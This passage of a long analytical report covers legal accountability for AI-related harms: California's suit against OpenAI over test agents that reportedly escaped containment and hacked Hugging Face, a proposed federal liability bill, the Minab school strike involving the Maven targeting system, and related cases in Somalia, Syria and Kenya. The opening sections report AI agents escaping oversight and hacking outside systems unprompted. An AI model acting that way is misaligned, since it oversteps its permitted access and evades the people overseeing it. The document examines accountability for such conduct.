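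The request about new models goes further than any remedy considered so far. Unlike damages, this order would apply before a harm occurs. But it would require a judge in one state to supervise research that affects the whole country, probably without staff who could assess a guardrail.

California filed its suit on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters calls it the first state suit over the cyberattacks, presumably because Florida's case began with ChatGPT. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes two claims, and neither requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack anything.

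The first is unfair competition. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A court can decide this by comparing OpenAI's statements with its conduct. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds the allegation that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them.

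The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public is entitled to enjoy, such as a clean river or an open road. The state argues that OpenAI endangered public safety and impeded Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. American states have brought similar claims against opioid companies, with mixed results. Public nuisance best fits a continuing hazard, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

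That is why the number of incidents matters so much to the state. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than the company had disclosed publicly. If those incidents resembled the one in July, the danger looks continuous and a promise to be more careful looks inadequate. But losing control could also mean that an agent opened one forbidden web page. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and that it responded to subpoenas with only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A judge could order OpenAI to disclose more, as the court in Minnesota did with UnitedHealth. None of the state's allegations has been tested at trial, and OpenAI may contest the count.

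Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, make its testing and development safe, and pay. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but it could be enormous if the court counted every consumer who received a false assurance. The order about testing may therefore matter more than the money, though somebody would have to define "safe" precisely enough for a judge to enforce it.

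OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published its findings, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to cooperate with the attorney general. His objection has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked other companies. But it resembles the argument for Tesla that a manufacturer shouldn't have to do more than its competitors. And if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI can hardly claim that the breach was unforeseeable.

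Other states have asked questions without suing. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that want an account of the breach. OpenAI therefore faces many forums, none of which specialises in AI accidents as the NTSB does in transport accidents.

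### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In October 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a bill that would fill the gap in the CFAA. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, summarises its main provisions:

| Who | What they must have done | State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Run an AI agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Knowledge that they are running it, and recklessness about the harm | Liability under the CFAA |
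| Developers | Failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place | They knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | Criminal and civil liability |
| Both | Committed a CFAA hacking offence, attempted one or conspired to commit one | Whatever the offence requires | The US attorney general and state attorneys general can sue to stop them |

The **operator** test replaces intentional access with knowing operation. That solves the problem in the July case, since OpenAI obviously knew it was running the agents. The outcome then depends on who has to be reckless. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent "recklessly causes" damage, which seems to attribute the recklessness to the software. But Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, said he wanted to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

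The two readings lead to opposite results for Alice, whose assistant hacked a cloud provider to book her class. She knowingly ran it, but she was not reckless, because she had told it to ask before doing anything serious. Under Hawley's version, she has no reason to worry. If the agent's recklessness is enough, she could face a federal hacking case for what it did while she slept. Hawley's version is clearly better. Courts don't know how to establish that an AI system was aware of a risk, and punishing people for an awareness that only their software had would in effect impose liability without fault.

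The wording also matters to businesses that buy agents. Dickinson Wright reports that one big AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms to make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A small company could then be liable as an operator and unable to recover its losses from the developer, which has much more control over whether the agent hacks.

The **developer** test is less demanding than it looks when applied to OpenAI. The company knew that its agents could hack, because it was running a test to measure that ability. Any serious developer will know the same about its own advanced models. A case would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence claim, except that the defendant might go to prison. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly or "face prison time".

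The phrase "had reason to know" is the most useful part of the test, because without it a developer could protect itself by not testing its models for hacking. It is also the most objectionable part, because it could make a criminal of a developer who honestly never considered the danger. Hawley's earlier outline covered only companies that know what their agents can do and fail to build safeguards.

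Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a panel in Washington warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. The bill makes intent unnecessary rather than assuming it. The law already punishes carelessness in some cases. Prosecutors in Arizona, for example, charged Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide after the Uber crash. But someone died in that crash, while this bill could apply to a breach in which a company loses some private code and suffers brief disruption.

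Her case also suggests who might be prosecuted. OpenAI's report does not identify who decided that the tests needed no closer monitoring, but it records that on 27 June the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. If a prosecutor needs an individual with reason to know, the obvious candidate is whoever was on duty that day, although that person probably had no say in how OpenAI built the test. To avoid creating another moral crumple zone, the bill would need to tie criminal liability to authority over the safeguards. Murphy's remark about the heads of companies suggests he wants this.

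Other objections are political. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares the bill to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers drove off in one of its cars. The comparison works when a criminal deliberately uses an agent to hack somebody. It doesn't fit the July breach, because nobody was directing the agents and OpenAI was still testing them. RedState also says that the people who commit an intrusion should be liable for it, but no person committed the July intrusion, so under that principle nobody would be liable.

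Its other argument is that heavy liability would slow American companies in their race with China. Hawley's fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst raised the same concern at a hearing on 30 September, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation. RedState doubts that the bill will get anywhere in the current Congress. The concern is fair if nobody can say in advance which safeguards count as "reasonable", because a cautious company might then abandon useful work to keep its executives out of prison. A published list of minimum safeguards would remove much of that uncertainty. But breaches slow companies down too. After July, OpenAI shut down the model that led the attack and delayed training its most advanced systems, though no new law required either step.

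## The missile strike on a school in Minab

The US military used its normal process for choosing targets in the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran. An AI system helped prepare the target list, and people reviewed it before the launch. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI's agents acted without anyone telling them to attack.

### What is established

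On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school while children were in class. The school stood on land that had once been part of the naval base next to it, which belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces.

A UN fact-finding mission of three independent experts reported on the strike in September. According to the activist site YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that one missile hit the lower floor and a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. It concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile meant for the base. The same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission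 on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), so the mission is hard to dismiss as friendly to Tehran.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

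Counts of the dead differ:

- **156**, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Minab's prosecutor gave the same total with a slightly different breakdown.
- **157**, including 123 children, from independent investigators whom Shalev cites.
- **168**, from Iranian state media, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.
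- **182**, in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which counted 168 students and 14 teachers. It probably mistook the total for the number of pupils.

The UN mission says more than 150 people died, including about 120 children. The totals of 156 and 157 are easier to check because they come with breakdowns, but most of the figures come from Iranian officials. Early UN statements said almost all the dead were women and girls, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*, but in ABC Color's breakdown, 73 of the 120 pupils were boys.

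### How the school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account of it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation that the Los Angeles Times also published, as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described a series of missed opportunities rather than one disastrous decision. Readers can check parts of their account against satellite images but have to take the officials' word for the rest.

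| What went wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The main military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials; commercial satellite images show separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018 |
| An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database | Unnamed officials |
| Centcom set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency | People briefed on the inquiry, as ARY News reports from the *New York Times* |
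| The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets | Unnamed officials; US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site, after cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one | Unnamed officials |
| Some Centcom staff expected the Maven Smart System, the AI software they used, to flag old or inconsistent information | Unnamed officials; Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault |

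The officials may have reasons to stress some causes over others. For instance, someone who opposed the staff cuts will tend to attribute more to them. Planners had started work before the war, so the strike rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, doesn't measure the time available for each review.

The age of the images is also puzzling. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 already showed the school's brightly painted walls. Either the military's images were older than reported and nobody had updated the file, or they did show a school and nobody recognised it.

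Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* reports that, according to the UN document, the US also relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it sufficiently. If so, the planners had a current reason to attack the building, and its old classification only partly explains the strike. The officials in the Bloomberg investigation emphasise the old classification instead, so it remains uncertain how much the intelligence about the commander influenced the decision.

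Before the cuts, civilian-protection staff routinely mapped the people and buildings around a target and suggested safer ways to attack it, although no rule required this. The officials could not say whether such a review would have saved the school. It seems more likely than the other missing checks to have saved it, because its purpose was to find civilians.

### What Maven did

Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and lets staff manage an operation from choosing targets to directing forces. The school was entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other potential targets, and was among those then recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

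The reporting does not show that software selected the school as a target on its own. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was already high on Centcom's priority list, and the proposed target still had to pass human review. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have given it, unlike Sparrow's imaginary bomber, which picked out the surrendering soldiers itself.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". There is a strong case that people, rather than AI, failed in Minab. The wrong classification and the misplaced note were years old, and armed forces have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant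 to catch the error listed the embassy's old address.

But the officials criticized how people behaved once they had the software. Staff who believe a program checks for old information have less reason to check for it themselves, which is the kind of automation bias seen in the medical experiments. And if they prepare a whole list in minutes, nobody may look at any one site long enough to notice a football pitch.

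After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that the Pentagon could have asked for such a check before the war, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

### Did anyone really decide?

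Before an American strike, a target normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, weapons planners, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. This process is far more serious than one Cigna doctor approving a denial in 1.2 seconds. The reviewers were presumably competent, and the commanders at least had the authority to refuse, but they had too little time and, above all, too little information.

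If every reviewer starts from the same wrong entry, six reviews may be little better than one. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Guard facility will ask whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians nearby, but she has no particular reason to ask whether the building is a school. The line-up that followed the face recognition match in Detroit had the same weakness.

The file described the target as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and whoever approved the strike decided that such a facility was worth attacking. By the officials' account, nobody in 2026 seems to have reassessed whether the building was one, because the database already listed it that way.

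An approver could decide that too if the file showed a recent image and the date someone last verified what the building was. The system could also block any target that nobody had rechecked within, say, a year. This would slow strikes on the first day of a war, and commanders would have to accept hitting fewer targets.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of war does not let an approver simply rely on the file. The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

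- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum;
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
- call it off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian;
- warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit.

Another article says that attackers must presume a school is civilian if there is doubt. The US never ratified the treaty, but it accepts that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, also requires feasible precautions.

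"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The US and Israel chose when this war began, so Washington largely created its own time pressure, unlike an army under surprise attack, which may have only minutes to check a target. Verification would also have taken little effort, because commercial satellite images showed the school's walls and playground.

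The UN mission found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also called the strike a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The missile hit the building Centcom had aimed at, but an attack is legally indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective.

CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's conclusion that the US attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This finding of recklessness is less secure than the finding about verification, because the mission had to infer what American staff were aware of without evidence from them. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied images, videos, munitions and Iranian statements. According to Shalev, it also wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

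Anyone who attacks 1,000 targets from old files must know that some files are probably wrong, much as Matthias's manufacturer knew that its lift would sometimes strand somebody. But that doesn't mean they know that a particular building might be a school. Courts also disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people for reckless attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge.

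### Analysts and commanders

The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 seems to have done more than anyone else to prevent the error. The people who ran two unconnected systems deserve more of the blame than the analyst, who could be faulted for not pressing the point. The staff who prepared the target in 2026 are more exposed to prosecution. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, which covers negligence as well as deliberate neglect, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that they suspected anything was wrong.

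That would also be the easiest way to create a moral crumple zone. A junior targeting officer could lose her career over one entry among hundreds, while the people who set the pace and removed the specialists kept theirs.

Command responsibility is a rule that lets a court convict a superior for crimes that subordinates committed. It has four requirements:

1. A subordinate committed a crime.
2. The commander had effective control over that subordinate.
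3. The commander knew of the crime, or had reason to know.
4. The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to punish it.

The standard case of command responsibility is a commander who hears that his troops are shooting prisoners and does nothing. In Minab, the obstacle is the first requirement, that a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone below the commander was merely careless, there may be no crime for him to answer for. Maven can't be the guilty subordinate either, because it is software. As software takes over more of the preparation for strikes, there may be fewer people whose guilt could make a commander liable.

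A commander who personally ordered the strike could still be directly guilty if he was reckless and the law requires no more than recklessness. Commanders' duty to punish crimes by their subordinates also continues after the attack. If a subordinate did commit a crime, a superior who then suppressed the inquiry would breach that duty. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. Cooper ordered the investigation, although his own command had carried out the strike. CNA reports that the Pentagon has since moved the inquiry to a higher level.

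American military courts are the most realistic place for a prosecution, but they depend on the government that launched the missiles. Neither the US nor Iran is a member of the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but prosecutors could then also investigate the Iranian officials whom the UN mission accuses of murder and torture. Some other countries can try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad. They would usually need to have the suspect in custody first, though, and a serving president is immune.

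### Palantir and its suppliers

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven, and that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some inside Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. There is no public evidence that they knew staff were relying on Maven to catch outdated information, but if they knew, Palantir should have corrected the misunderstanding.

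A lawsuit might not settle the question, because a judge could dismiss the families' claim against Palantir before anyone examined how Maven had handled the school. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product conformed to them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about and the government did not. American courts have also rejected claims against contractors who worked closely with troops in combat.

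A company that supplied an AI model for use inside such a system would be further removed from the strike. Blaming it would require evidence that the model had made a mistake, such as omitting a warning when it summarised a file. According to the officials, the warning was in another system, so there may have been no warning in the file for a model to omit. The supplier might still have to justify selling its model for targeting at all, but that would be equally true if the missile had hit a naval headquarters.

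### Political leaders and the state

The Trump administration demanded the overwhelming first assault, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection units, cutting their total staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Trump and Hegseth can be responsible for increasing the risk of such an error even if neither had heard of the school. They controlled how fast the military worked and how many people checked for civilians, while the officers at the end of the process controlled much less.

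The Biden administration had built up those units after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because the military misidentified its target. The Pentagon had since largely undone its own fix for a known weakness. Congress can question Hegseth about that, restrict his budget or impeach him. A criminal case against the president is much less likely, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have immunity for exercising their core constitutional powers, which probably include command of the armed forces.

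A state is responsible if its conduct breached an international obligation, even if no individual is found guilty. Whatever a country's armed forces do counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceeded their orders, so it makes no difference whether the fault lay with an analyst, an admiral or the software. A responsible state must stop the violation and make full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. The UN mission called on the US to compensate the victims fully and ensure that such attacks do not happen again.

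State responsibility is the easiest kind to establish but one of the hardest to enforce, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Iran sued the US there in 1989, after an American warship mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Iran's case relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty. The US announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty, and Iran now has no obvious way to bring the Minab strike before the court.

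Political relations can matter more than the law. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the US apologised to China and paid $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The US wanted to repair its relations with China, and it has had no comparable reason to satisfy Iran.

### Nine months later

By late November 2026, there was no public record that the US had disciplined or charged anyone, or paid any compensation. The Pentagon's investigators had interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still says the incident is under investigation. The White House dismissed the UN mission's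 parent body, the Human Rights Council, as a source of "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the mission's findings no credibility and noted that the US had withdrawn from the council.

On 24 November, a court in Tehran heard the families' claim for damages against the US government, its president and Israel's leaders. The school's enrolment records and satellite images were in evidence, and surviving pupils testified. An AI expert told the court that using AI does not relieve people of the duty to verify a target. According to the Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*, none of the defendants appeared or submitted a defence, and the judge has not yet given a verdict.

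Even if the families win, they will have trouble collecting the money outside Iran, because other countries' courts generally treat a foreign state's military acts as immune. The Tehran court took the case partly under a 2012 law that allows claims against foreign governments on the basis of reciprocity. American courts have ordered Iran to pay billions of dollars to victims of terrorism, and Iran has refused.

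Iran also says it has taken the case to courts in the US and four European countries, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). The American suit would face a statute that preserves the US government's immunity from damages claims arising abroad or from combat.

ABC Color reports that a father named Zarei searched morgues and hospitals for four days before he found the remains of his son Ali. Zarei wants Trump to apologise and stand trial, and he wants to know how and why a country with the best satellites and radar attacked the school. Sparrow thought that relatives were owed this kind of answer. The Pentagon could give much of it by publishing its report, even if no court hears the case.

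## Harm across borders: Somalia, Syria, Kenya and the autonomous weapons talks

The families in Minab know whose missiles hit the school, even though Washington has not formally accepted responsibility. Other victims of airstrikes cannot establish who attacked them. On 10 November 2026, a strike in the mountains of northern Somalia killed Abdirahman Gabayre Dirir, 28, and Awil Anjel Mohamed, 25, who were gathering frankincense, according to a relative. Axadle's *Civilians reportedly killed in covert UAE and US airstrikes in Somalia*, which relays an investigation by the Guardian, reports that the only foreign forces bombing that area are those of the US and the United Arab Emirates. The US military's Africa Command (AFRICOM) denied carrying out the strike, and the Emirates did not answer questions about it.

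There is no evidence that AI played any part in these deaths. But a family that can't find out which air force killed their relatives is unlikely to learn whether software helped choose the target.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. This early version was computer vision, software that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, compared American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. Airwars compiles its records from official statements, news reports, photographs, videos and social media posts, as The Intercept (2020) describes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts:

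| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the 153 later strikes had been as deadly on average as the earlier ones, they would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths can be attributed to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it could have contributed to the rise in deaths without making any strike less accurate. The evidence that strikes became less accurate is weak. The share that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, and with numbers this small the change could be due to chance.

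These figures show a correlation, but they cannot show that AI caused any of the deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could explain the figures. To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would have to compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

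Shabibi concludes, more modestly, that nothing in the data suggests AI reduced the harm. That is fair, although the looser rules that could have caused the increase could just as easily have hidden an improvement. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Like its critics, the company has trouble supporting its claim, because the records that might do so are classified.

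The death counts are weaker evidence of unequal power than what the people behind Maven told Manson. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. The first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, though that figure may not apply to Somalia, since they were first trained on drone footage from there. If Manson is right, the military tried out an unreliable technology where mistakes would do the military the least harm, even though they would harm Somali civilians as much as they would harm people anywhere else.

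The US military also judges for itself whether it has killed civilians. By June 2026 AFRICOM had accepted responsibility for six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars listed 103 incidents with up to 170 deaths, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*. Some of the gap may reflect honest doubt about reports from areas where the militant group al-Shabab is fighting. But The Intercept (2019) found signs that AFRICOM might be counting every man of military age as a combatant, which would lower the official count of civilian deaths without anyone checking who the men were.

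The Guardian reported that a strike on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. AFRICOM confirmed that it had bombed the area at the time, but found that the evidence did not meet its standard, which is roughly that civilian deaths were more likely than not. AFRICOM did not say whether it had interviewed any relatives, witnesses or hospital staff, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*.

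Even when a military admits killing civilians, it may hold no one responsible. The Pentagon accepted that a drone strike in 2018 had killed a Somali woman, Luul, and her young daughter, Mariam, but its inquiry found that the crew had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). If those procedures were too lax, there should have been a second inquiry into whoever wrote them.

### The farm workers near Barisha

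In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old labourer called Barakat home after a day at an olive press. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

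The software's influence is much easier to see here than in Somalia. If the account is right, the commander probably would not have attacked the vehicle without Maven's detection. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander mistakenly treated it as a threat. His own troops were 300 metres away. To judge whether his error was excusable or reckless, an investigator would need to know whether the screen labelled it a vehicle or an enemy vehicle, how long he had to decide and whether anyone looked at the men inside.

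The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only when Manson's book appeared in 2026, so for nearly seven years Barakat could not have known to ask about it. Armies have good reason to hide their methods during a raid, but that reason is weak seven years later, when the target is dead and the Pentagon is making a successor to the same software a permanent programme.

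Another family received a little more. In February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them, according to Airwars. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the Pentagon confirmed the following year that a man had died, and that an American general sent the family a letter of condolence. An official had boasted of using AI in these strikes, but Central Command later said that it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the command can't say which targets came from the software, no outside investigator can work out whether the software makes particular kinds of mistakes. Recording whether the software identified each target would take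 little effort, and the military could show the record to an inspector while keeping it secret from its enemies.

### Why the survivors cannot sue

Even if the Pentagon released everything about Barisha, Barakat would still have to get past immunity, a legal protection that stops a court from hearing a claim however strong the evidence is. The statute that protects the US government from the Minab families' claim for damages would also protect it from his.

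Asking for something other than money doesn't necessarily help. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. His family asked an American court only to declare the strike unlawful. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington refused, ruling that the choice of military targets is a political question for the president and Congress. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that the law required this but added that "congressional oversight is a joke".

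Courts in other countries face a different obstacle, which is state immunity. Italian courts let victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany, but in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that this violated Germany's immunity, even though nobody disputed the crimes. The rule reasonably aims to stop each country's judges from putting other countries' wars on trial. It applies equally to every state on paper, but in practice it benefits states that bomb other countries far more than the countries they bomb.

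Bin Ali Jaber's relatives had also sued Germany in 2014 for allowing the US to relay drone signals through its base at Ramstein. Suing Germany avoided American immunity. Germany's constitutional court rejected their complaint in July 2025. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only if there is a serious danger that another state is systematically violating international law, and it found that the case did not meet that test. People who cannot sue at home or in the powerful country can look for a third country that hosts part of the system. This strategy has so far worked better in Kenya.

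### Facebook's ranking system and a court in Nairobi

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, does not have the immunity a state would have. It has argued instead that Kenyan courts lack jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the case.

In October 2021, during the war between Ethiopia's government and forces from the Tigray region, a Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, as Tigrayan and linked him to the rebels. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that users called him a "snake". Some urged others to hurry, complaining that the posts would only warn him. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

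His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to take the posts down. In December 2022 he sued Meta in Kenya, where the contractor Sama moderated Facebook posts from much of Africa. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International and lives in Kenya, joined the suit because Facebook users had falsely accused him, too, of working for the rebels. The third claimant is the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the country's constitution. The claimants want a fund of about $2.4 billion for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

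They make two complaints. One is that people failed to remove the posts. The other is that Facebook's ranking system, the software that chooses what each user sees, promoted the posts. Only the second is about an automated decision, because nobody at Meta had to decide to show a particular post to a particular man in Bahir Dar.

The High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) sets out Meta's reasons for wanting the case struck out:

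- Kenya's constitution does not apply to events in Ethiopia.
- Meta is a Delaware company with no staff or infrastructure in Kenya, and its contractor stopped moderating there in March 2023.
- Facebook's users agreed to terms that send disputes to courts in California.
- A Kenyan court could not put into effect an order about Facebook's algorithm.

The third argument would have sent Meareg to a country whose law shields platforms from most claims about what their users post.

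On 3 April 2025, Judge L. N. Mugambi rejected Meta's application. He held that the case concerned constitutional rights as well as a contract, and that the court had power to consider what moderators in Kenya did or failed to do, even if the effects were felt elsewhere. He did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. He asked the chief justice to appoint at least three judges to hear the case. One question he listed for them is how far a Kenyan court's jurisdiction extends over digital decisions that harm people in other countries, so Meta can contest the point again. Amnesty International (2025) reports that Meta's lawyers also asked for permission to appeal.

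The ruling fits the complaint about moderation better than the one about ranking, because the moderators worked in Nairobi, while engineers presumably designed the ranking system in California. The claimants say the system also showed such posts to users in Kenya, which gives them a second link to the country, but the judge relied on the moderators. Meta brought their work to Nairobi by hiring a contractor and has since ended the arrangement there. If it moderated African posts from Europe, or with software alone, the next family in Meareg's position might have no comparable basis for suing in Kenya.

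Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, which wants more outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side. The moderators' own lawsuits have moved slowly even after a win on jurisdiction. Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed them to sue Meta over their working conditions and dismissals, but in February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026).

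Nearly four years after Meareg filed his case, no court has tried it. According to Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya’s High Court on Thursday*, the parties were due back before the High Court on 12 November 2026, where Meta opposed the claimants' attempt to add new evidence. In August, Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to 29 American states that accused it of designing addictive products for young people, and to change its platforms in the US. Antena 3's *Meta plătește 18 miliarde de dolari în SUA, dar scapă de răspundere* notes that this agreement does nothing for Meareg. The two cases involve different claims. The states also had whole departments of lawyers, and Meta had to respond to their demands in a court whose authority it couldn't escape.

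### Who writes the rules for autonomous weapons

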